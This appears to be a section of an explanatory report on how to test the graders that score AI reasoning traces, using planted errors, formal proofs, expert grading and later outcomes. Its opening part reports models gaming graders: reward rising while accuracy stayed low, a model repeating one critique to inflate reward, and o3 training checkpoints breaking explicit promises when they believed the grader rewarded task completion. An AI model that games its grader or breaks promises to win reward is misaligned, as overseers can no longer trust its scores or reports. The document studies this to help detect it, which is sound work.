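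A model can learn to get higher scores from a grader without becoming more accurate. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using only a step grader's scores. The scores rose close to the maximum while accuracy stayed below 4%. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for correct judgments and for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, the model had learned to repeat the same critique many times, and the reward for critiques kept rising while the reward for correct judgments fell.

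A model may also learn to seek the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

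To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were checkpoints that OpenAI saved at different points while training o3 for capability, without safety training.

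| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. As training went on, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader over users or developers on coding-style choices, while their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The checkpoints were not released models, and the trend varied between tests, so the figures don't measure how reward-seeking o3 itself was.

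A model's good grades from a step grader may depend on its beliefs about grading. An agent might mention an inconvenient log entry only because it expects a grader to look for it. Testing the grader on more graded traces wouldn't reveal this, since the agent would keep mentioning such entries. Developers could instead adapt the two-document method to test whether the agent still reports contrary evidence when it believes that graders don't look for it.

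Developers should also remeasure the grader's error rates on traces from the newly trained model, because the earlier rates may no longer apply. It helps to keep a separate set of checks that never affects training, since a check is no longer independent once the model learns to pass it.

### Checks that need no answer key

One way to check a grader is to plant an error in a reasoning trace and see whether the grader flags it. This needs no answer key, because the tester knows which step they changed. To estimate a catch rate near 70% to within 5 percentage points, they would need about 320 planted errors. To measure false flags, they would also need steps they know to be sound.

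Planted errors can test whether a grader notices missing support as well as false claims. Suppose an agent measured memory use per row before and after an upgrade and found that it had doubled. A tester could delete the measurement but leave the conclusion, and the grader should then mark the conclusion as unsupported. Testers who use this method assume that a grader that catches planted errors will also catch natural ones, but planted errors may well be easier to spot. Yeadon and colleagues avoided planting errors because an inserted flaw may not resemble the mistakes models make.

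For some deductive steps, a formal proof can replace the grader's judgment. A person or model translates the step into a formal language, and a proof checker verifies that the conclusion follows. Comparing the grader's verdicts with the checker's gives error rates that don't depend on anyone's opinion, provided the translation is faithful. But a failed proof attempt doesn't show that a step is invalid, so the tester also needs steps with formal disproofs. Applying these error rates to steps that aren't deductive assumes that a grader good at deduction is also good at weighing evidence. That is a large assumption for the data-job trace, where the most important step infers a cause from a date.

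Independent experts can grade some reasoning steps directly. They should work from the same evidence as the grader without seeing its verdicts, and at least two should grade each step to reveal any disagreements. Experts who agree only 80% of the time can't establish that a grader is right 95% of the time. Extending their results to other steps assumes that the steps they can judge resemble the ones they can't, which becomes less plausible as models take on problems that few people understand.

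In some fields, the correct answer becomes known later, when a forecast proves right or wrong or engineers find the fault. Graders can record their grades now and compare them with what happened. This tests the grader's confidence in conclusions, but it is a weaker test of its grades for steps, since good reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* makes the limit precise for graders that write out their thinking and learn only whether their verdict on the final outcome was right. The information in that thinking about which steps are correct is at least

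uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the grader's errors − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know which steps are correct.

The first and last terms are conditional on what the grader knows before it starts writing. Suppose that a right and a wrong outcome are equally likely given that knowledge, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that the grader's final verdict is wrong 5% of the time, which subtracts 0.29 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are correct might leave only a 1% chance of being wrong about the answer, which subtracts another 0.08 bits. The thinking must then contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.08 = 0.63 bits of information about the steps. In a messy investigation, knowing which steps are correct might still leave a 30% chance of being wrong, which subtracts 0.88 bits instead of 0.08. The total is then negative, so the grader's success with outcomes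 guarantees nothing about its grades for steps.

The paper's results fit this pattern. Training on outcomes raised one small model's score for finding errors in mathematics from 60.3 to 85.2. On agent tasks, the model correctly located the first error in 49.1% of traces, up only from 43.7%, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

The outcomes that later show whether the grader was right also tend to be known only for a biased selection of cases. If a company goes back to the old version only when the grader passes the agent's advice to do so, it will learn when the grader passed bad advice but will seldom learn which good advice it failed. The company could correct this by also following the advice in a random sample of the failed cases where going back by mistake would do little harm.
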